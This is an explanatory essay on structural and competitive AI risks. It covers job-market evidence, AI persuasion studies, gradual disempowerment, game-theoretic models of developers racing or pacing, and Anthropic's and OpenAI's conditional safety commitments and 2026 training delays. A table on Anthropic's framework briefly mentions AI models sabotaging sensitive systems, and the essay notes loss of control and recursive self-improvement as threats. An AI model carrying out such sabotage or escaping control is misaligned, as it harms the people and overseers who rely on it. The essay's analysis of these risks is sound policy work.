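If several developers scan the same library, its maintainer may receive several reports of the same flaw in different formats. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It is meant to collect AI-assisted reports, verify them, rank them by urgency and send them to the people who can act. Commey notes that the clearinghouse has begun receiving and ranking reports but has published no figures on how quickly they lead to repairs.

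Governments can also reach organisations that a developer like Anthropic is unlikely to prioritise as partners, such as a small town's water company, whose customers need protection as much as a large bank's do. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged policymakers to treat the growth of these skills as an urgent national security risk.

Public money and national priorities still leave gaps in protection between countries. Mosk warns that Glasswing's restricted access made software security more unequal between firms in different countries. A government may welcome this if it sees some of those countries as adversaries. But criminals can use a poorly defended computer abroad to attack a well-defended country, and a pathogen made from an unscreened DNA order can cross any border.

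## Harms that no single AI system causes

Software patches and DNA screening protect people from attackers and accidents, but some harms involve neither. Suppose a thousand firms each hire one fewer trainee because an AI model can do the work they used to give to trainees. A thousand young people would still be looking for a first job, even though every model worked as intended and no firm did anything wrong.

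### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers have often divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives so that reasonable choices lead to harm. To recognise it, they ask what would happen if one person or company behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and an attack might not have happened if one criminal had held back. If the danger would have been about the same anyway, its cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

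One example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, but because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to start the war and widen it.

Real cases often have several kinds of cause. Commercial pressure, for example, made an accident more likely in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a car that braked too often would look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project.

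Similar pressure can affect a whole labour market. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 to train a junior employee whose skills later bring in $30,000, spread evenly over the industry's ten firms because workers change jobs. A firm that trains someone gets back only $3,000, so it saves $7,000 by not training, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten firms train one junior each, every firm gains $20,000 compared with none of them training. Firms may have trained juniors anyway because the juniors' routine work covered the cost. Once an AI model does that work more cheaply, firms lose this reason to train them.

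Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a related result about working hours. In a simplified market with fixed total revenue and fixed pay, under certain conditions every firm uses higher productivity to produce more, although firms and workers would all be better off if none did. Dasdan conjectures that wages and job security follow the same logic. The assumption of fixed revenue matters a lot, because in many real markets lower prices attract more customers, and firms then need more staff.

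An AI developer cannot remove this pressure by refusing to sell to firms that hire fewer trainees, because those firms can buy a similar model elsewhere.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because they do most of the work and much of the spending. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

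If AI replaces most human work, companies and governments will depend less on people. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster, cheaper rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder version of this scenario, people remain well off but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food, and humanity may die out.

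The scenario can occur even if every AI system obeys. A model that helps a company cut its wage bill contributes to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. The account's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people have historically organised, protested and changed the rules. Jedlička finds this only partly reassuring, because the resulting conflict could itself be severe and could begin before the AI that people fear exists.

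Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they doubt it would succeed because the companies that profit from replacing people would also gain influence over the governments that might stop them. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when workers can still strike and politicians still need their taxes, and weaker for a later stage in which a strike would cost an employer nothing. Nobody knows how long the early stage would last, and the evidence on jobs suggests the United States is still near its beginning.

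### What has happened to jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the approximately 1.6 million layoffs American employers make each month. These layoffs are not rising steadily. A separate count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

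The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022. The difference between the two estimates, 111,000, is not the number of jobs AI has created, because the construction figure is measured against a trend and those jobs end when the buildings are finished. They also go to different people, since a laid-off graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician on a building site in Louisiana.

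The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

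Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or grew where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Similarly, Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially for the young, because people take longer to find a new job.

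Other researchers have found much less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was already widespread. The graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

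These findings are partly compatible, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. AI may not be the main cause of the gap. In a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before AI tools became common, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. They describe their results as early indicators rather than proof of cause.

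The effect may also grow. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects AI to displace more workers after 2027, perhaps up to 9% of workers in total. In the past, clerical and other routine jobs disappeared mostly during recessions, so a calm year may not show what will happen in the next one. Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, expects people to do less of the work themselves and spend more time checking and supervising AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Current figures show no sign of unemployment rising to that range, although the period he gave has years left.

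### What Anthropic can do about jobs

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to deal with this problem, so its record is a useful test. Its Economic Index matches the requests people make to Claude with tasks on the US government's list of what each occupation does, and classifies each use as replacing a worker's effort or adding to it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have collected this information, and publishing it helped Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate the occupations where AI mostly replaces effort from those where it mostly adds to it.

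*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used the same index and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found changes in employment but not in base pay. The studies cover different workers and periods, and the wage study, which comes from an investment firm, has data only up to 2025. The index gives researchers a common starting point, but it cannot settle the dispute because it does not record employers' hiring or pay decisions.

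The index also covers only Claude. If a call centre switches from Claude to an open-weight model, the index will show less automation even though the call centre is just as automated as before. Governments have tax and employment records for the whole economy, and Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* urges them to use such data to track job losses.

Amodei's other proposals include tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, grants for training, and wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would add long-term income support, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. A company that recommends higher taxes on its own industry is more credible than one that asks only for subsidies,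 though it can gain goodwill from proposing taxes even if they never pass.

Almost all of these measures need a government. Wage insurance that covers half of lost earnings would pay $7,500 a year to someone who earned $60,000 and can now find only a $45,000 job. Anthropic could afford that for a few thousand people. If all of Goldman's 9% of American workers, about 14 million people, needed it at once, the insurance would cost about $105 billion a year. Anthropic also cannot make other developers contribute, so if it set aside money for displaced workers on its own, it would bear a cost that its competitors avoided.

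A developer has some influence over how customers use its product. Amodei says Anthropic helps customers find ways to do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. But customers decide whom to employ, and another developer can offer them a product designed to replace their staff.

### Persuasion and public opinion

AI models can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

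*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

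Popular chatbots might have similar leanings that nobody chose, perhaps because developers train them on similar text and reward similar answers. This would be a structural problem, whereas a company that secretly told its chatbot to campaign would be misusing it. The eight-week result is fairly reassuring, since an accidental leaning should have less effect than a deliberate effort. But it covers a single policy over two months, and people may use chatbots for decades. It also does not show whether they would still encounter views their chatbot rarely mentions.

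Open persuasion could cause trouble even if every campaign followed the law. If one party uses AI canvassers, its opponents have good reason to use them too. The effects on votes might largely cancel out, leaving voters with far more political messages and less reason to trust any of them. This is a prediction, and results from experiments may not hold in an election, where people can ignore the canvasser.

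A developer can test its chatbot for political leanings, publish the results, set the chatbot to present several views by default, and forbid customers from using it for covert campaigns. But if the developer has a quarter of all users and every chatbot has the same one-point leaning, removing the leaning from its own chatbot would reduce the average across users by only a quarter of a point. Only lawmakers and election authorities can limit campaign spending or require every AI canvasser to identify itself.

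### Students and schools

A student who asks a chatbot to write an essay is making an ordinary request, and a chatbot that writes it well is working as intended. But if millions of students do this every week, many may never learn to write.

Evidence on whether this is happening is limited. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

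A developer could act on this by making student accounts give hints instead of finished essays by default, but students can still use another company's chatbot. Developers could probably do more good by helping to fill the gap in research. They could offer a tutoring version to randomly chosen schools and let independent researchers compare the results with those of schools that didn't get it. They would still need the schools to take part.

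School authorities can set rules that apply to every chatbot at once, without needing AI companies to agree. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

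The bans support Jedlička's point that societies do resist. But they block useful explanations as well as finished essays, and a district has little control over how students use their phones at home. Supervised writing in class may work better for some purposes, since students have to do the work themselves whichever chatbots are available elsewhere.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed them all. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible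 to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming companies and governments kept to existing practices, and again assuming practical, affordable precautions.

| Highest-ranked risks | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
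| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores of the top five risks are so close that their order means little. The risk of inequality and unemployment ranked below them, but it was one of only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with precautions.

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A long rise in unemployment could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so events with the same percentage in the table can differ in severity. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

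The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. For nearly all the risks, both groups had a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Only 4% of the experts who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, so few had an obvious interest in shifting blame away from developers.

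The question put to the experts combined who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. A developer could therefore score highly for helping to cause unemployment even if it could do little to reduce it, so a high score does not mean the experts thought developers could solve the problem alone. Saeri and colleagues say that safeguards on a model cannot resolve harms that come from the structure of markets. They assign those harms to competition policy, labour protections and similar arrangements rather than to developers' safety teams.

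### Are these safety problems at all?

Some people would call unemployment, campaigning and homework ordinary policy questions. Societies dealt with all three before AI, through tax systems, election law and schools. Calling them safety problems could give AI companies too much say in matters that voters should decide and distract safety researchers from dangers only they can address.

Institutions that work on AI safety disagree about whether to group these harms with other AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists effects on jobs and human autonomy as "systemic risks" alongside misuse and malfunctions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that announced the company's June proposals, puts jobs in a separate economic framework. The government's proposed power to block a model would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and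 automated AI research that could make those dangers worse.

That separation makes sense when deciding whether to block a model. Before release, a regulator can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how many trainees the companies using it will stop hiring. An official who could ban a model for its expected effect on jobs or opinion would also have a lot of room for political favouritism.

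The objection is weaker if it means that existing institutions need nothing new. A tax office or school board can usually adjust to a technology that spreads over a generation, but AI may change the same work in every office within a few years. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond. Even a well-run school board lacks some of the information it needs, because only the developers know how often its students ask AI to explain something and how often they ask it to write the whole essay.

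## Whether one company can hold back while others compete

An AI developer that spends two extra months testing a model may lose customers and staff to a rival that releases a similar one sooner. If each developer expects the others to hurry, they may all hurry, even if each would rather go slower.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down but make a disaster less likely if that team wins. Teams can become more reckless when there are more of them or when they are more hostile to each other. They also take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that skipping one precaution might put it in front.

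Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in their 2019 paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treated the race as a collective action problem, which companies can sometimes solve. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other and all gain a lot from cooperation. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, if cheating brings little advantage, and if everyone suffers when nobody cooperates.

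In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

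### When two rivals would slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both companies are safe while neither is above the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both companies' profits.

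The danger depends only on the more capable company. If two companies are equally capable at the threshold and one slows down, the other moves ahead and the danger is the same as if both had raced, so slowing down protects nobody, including the company that did it.

Each company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits therefore grow at *α − β*. If both pace themselves, staying exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow at *g(α − β)*. Suppose the hazard *h* is the same however far above the threshold the leader is, and the companies discount future profits at a rate *r*. Starting level at the threshold, each company is worth the following multiple of its current yearly profit:

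*both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))*

*both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)*

With *r* = 0.10, *α − β* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit (1/0.08). Racing is worth 1/(0.06 + *h*) years, which is 14.3 at a hazard *h* of 0.01 and 9.1 at 0.05. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.02.

This compares the payoffs if both companies do the same thing, but one company cannot choose for the other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither company can gain by changing only its own. They find two cutoffs:

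*lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)*

*upper cutoff = (1 − g)α*

The lower cutoff is the break-even hazard, which is 0.02 in this example. The upper cutoff depends only on *α*, so calculating it requires another assumption. If *α* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.08, the upper cutoff is 0.06.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria |
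|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 26% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 39% | 9.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.08 | 55% | 7.1 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

Between the cutoffs, both companies would do better by pacing, but each still has a reason to race if it expects the other to. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 and a company that is slightly ahead stays at the threshold for a year while its rival races to catch up. The company gives up half a year's progress, which costs it about 6% of all later profits (0.5 × 0.12) but avoids only a 5% chance of losing everything. If both companies hold back for the year, each loses only about 2%, because its rival's slower progress makes up for the rest. A company will therefore accept the delay only if its rival does too.

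Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival always races, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company can still prefer to race if it is already very far past the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take so long that the delay would be worse than the danger. This is a reason to start pacing early, before the gap grows that large.

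In the top row of the table, both companies would race despite an enormous risk, a 10% chance of disaster in a decade, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered the harm to everyone else. An owner who cares about human survival has this reason to hold back, but a company with many shareholders may find it hard to act on.

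Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs would halve, because developers would give up less progress by keeping to the safety threshold. The model treats *g* as fixed, but in practice a developer can raise it a little for everyone by publishing its safety research. However, in a version of the model where danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

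The model leaves out a lot that matters. It includes only two companies, so no newcomer can enter and ignore their restraint. It also assumes that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers can't be sure of that, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The model is most useful for explaining why restraint can fail even when everyone would benefit from it, but it can't be used to determine which row of the table describes the present.

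### Why hidden models make restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before each company sees its rival's progress. A company that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it when the rival starts racing too. A longer delay makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

With the same figures as before, their formula gives the longest lag at which companies can still sustain pacing.

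| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | None |
| 0.021 | About 4 months |
| 0.025 | About 1.6 years |
| 0.03 | About 3.4 years |
| 0.05 | About 15 years |
| 0.06 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the case for pacing is only slightly better than the case for racing. The growth rates in this example are invented and describe a slow industry. If everything happened ten times as fast, which is closer to how AI companies have grown, each lag in the table would be a tenth as long.

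Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 finding that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But in their model each team makes only one choice, so it can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can respond, so a company has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to notice. Real developers make many choices over several years, which favours the newer model. But shortly before a decisive breakthrough there might be no time left to respond, and then the older result could apply.

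### How people behave in a race

Companies may not calculate as carefully as the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race game. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long it would last.

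Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback, which only players who won or tied could have. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose unsafe development half the time faced a 30% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither was confirmed. Participants did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by the 338 participants.

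The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the baseline case of the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by just over 80%. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose safely or unsafely, the probability of an unsafe choice would rise from 50% to about 65%.

The paper takes its title from its finding about falling behind, but the evidence for that finding is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out how people had played in the first round. Being ahead does not appear to have made players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns only after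 their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm the patterns.

The researchers also built a model in which players follow one of four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent, or start unsafe and then copy the opponent. The model reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fitted the data best when it included a lot of random behaviour. Its explanation of the results is therefore plausible, though not strongly confirmed.

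The laboratory game also differs from the AI industry in that a player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster hits both companies. The experiment therefore can't show whether a shared danger would make people hold back. Its players were also individuals who played for a few rounds, while a company has a board, investors, lawyers and a reputation it may want to keep for years. Of these findings, the tendency to copy a rival seems the most likely to carry over to the industry. If it does, one company's visible carelessness could spread to others, and perhaps its visible precautions could too.

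### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's earlier safety framework included a stronger promise than most companies made, to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise in the February 2026 version. It explained that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

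The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the current ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
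| Helping expert teams make novel weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams, even if they try to steal the model |
| Sabotage by AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' behaviour and how staff monitor it | Show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, record all important development work and test the models' behaviour | Show that even states and company insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

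Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. For the last row, it expects only to lead the industry. Anthropic's post about the change cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. The report describes the standard needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible" and says meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

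Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to reach them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Admitting that it could not make the promise alone was more honest, and it showed governments where they would have to act.

The change still has a serious drawback. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back when rivals are racing, which is when such a promise matters most. Every company in a race can argue that a less careful rival winning would be worse. If they all accept this argument, each can continue without believing that the overall risk is acceptable.

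If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its policy requires it to say so in its risk report. It must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and oversight trust must then approve the report rather than just receive it. These rules could embarrass the company into being more cautious, but they do not require it to stop.

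### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some promises that apply only in particular competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead |
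| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Match or exceed the competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises apply when Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are all careful, which is when delaying would put it at the least disadvantage. Neither applies if, for example, Anthropic and two rivals have similar models and only one rival has good safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and one competitor is careless, so nothing in the table requires it to delay.

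That situation may be the most likely one. Amodei says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and the July version of the policy says Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves the company free to be more careful than it has promised, but gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

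These promises may soon matter. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. Under the July policy, a model can count as highly capable if AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. Anthropic's measure differs from METR's in that it covers capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to research. But the two are similar enough that Anthropic may soon have to judge whether a competitor is close behind.

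The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

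OpenAI's clause sets out when it may do less, unlike Anthropic's clauses, which set out when it will do more. OpenAI's trigger is clearer because a release is public, while Anthropic has to estimate how close its competitors are to something they may be keeping secret. But OpenAI's clause could let standards slip in stages. If a competitor's careless release makes OpenAI's safeguards look less useful, OpenAI may relax them a little, and another company can then cite OpenAI to justify relaxing its own. The requirement to stay more protective slows this process but may not stop it.

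A promise to hold back can be useful even if it depends on what rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, pacing lasts because each company expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing. An unconditional promise to go slowly would remove that threat and let a rival pull ahead. The most useful promise would be to hold back for as long as the rival does, with a way for each side to check on the other. Anthropic's second promise comes close, but it covers only highly capable models and requires strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will.

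### Whether a good example spreads

Amodei thinks a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour, a process he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Once a developer publishes its safety methods, other companies can copy them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so companies competing for the same people have to match those practices. Detailed public accounts of the risks also help society oversee the whole industry.

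Amodei's main example comes from hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

In its February review, Anthropic also cites as evidence the similar safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted and the filters against biological weapons that some companies added. It says its framework helped inform early AI policy, though it admits that governments had moved slowly.

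All this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the timing of the other frameworks does not prove that Anthropic caused them. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, which gave them another reason to write the frameworks. Companies facing the same risks and public pressure may also develop similar policies independently.

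Better evidence would come from the companies that supposedly followed Anthropic. Former employees or internal documents could show whether OpenAI changed a policy because of Anthropic. Researchers could ask people with several job offers what they told each company, then see whether the companies changed. Researchers could also compare practices that Anthropic adopted early with similar ones it never adopted. If both spread equally fast, Anthropic's example probably made little difference.

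If competitors matched one company's delay of a major model, that would be much stronger evidence that restraint can spread than if they copied its safety framework or its filter against biological weapons. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice and the filter affects few customers, but a company that delays a major model could lose its position in the market.

The hiring mechanism also has limited reach. It can influence companies that recruit from the same group of researchers, but it may have little effect on a developer in another country. In a weakest-link problem, the least careful capable developer matters most, and that developer may also care least about its reputation with Anthropic's recruits. FAR.AI found wide differences between leading developers' safeguards, which suggests that good practice has spread unevenly.

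If competitors copied Anthropic's first framework, they could also copy its decision to stop making unconditional promises. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a built-in tension, because a company has more influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. Judging the race to the top would require comparing the precautions Anthropic inspired with the acceleration it caused, and nobody has convincingly measured either. The mechanism is plausible, and it probably works best for visible practices that take few resources, among companies that compete for the same people.

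### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic took some more expensive precautions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. ABC News reports that the start moved from November to January, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

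Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are so close together.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise is at least some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

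Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period for all frontier developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

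### How much time a waiting period gains

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is far more capable than people. Using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, they found that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

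The effect is small because the company continues its research during the wait, using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 50% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would equal a little over nine days with the new one, so the company would lose less than five days. The total delay can still exceed the length of a single wait, because the company has to wait again after each major improvement.

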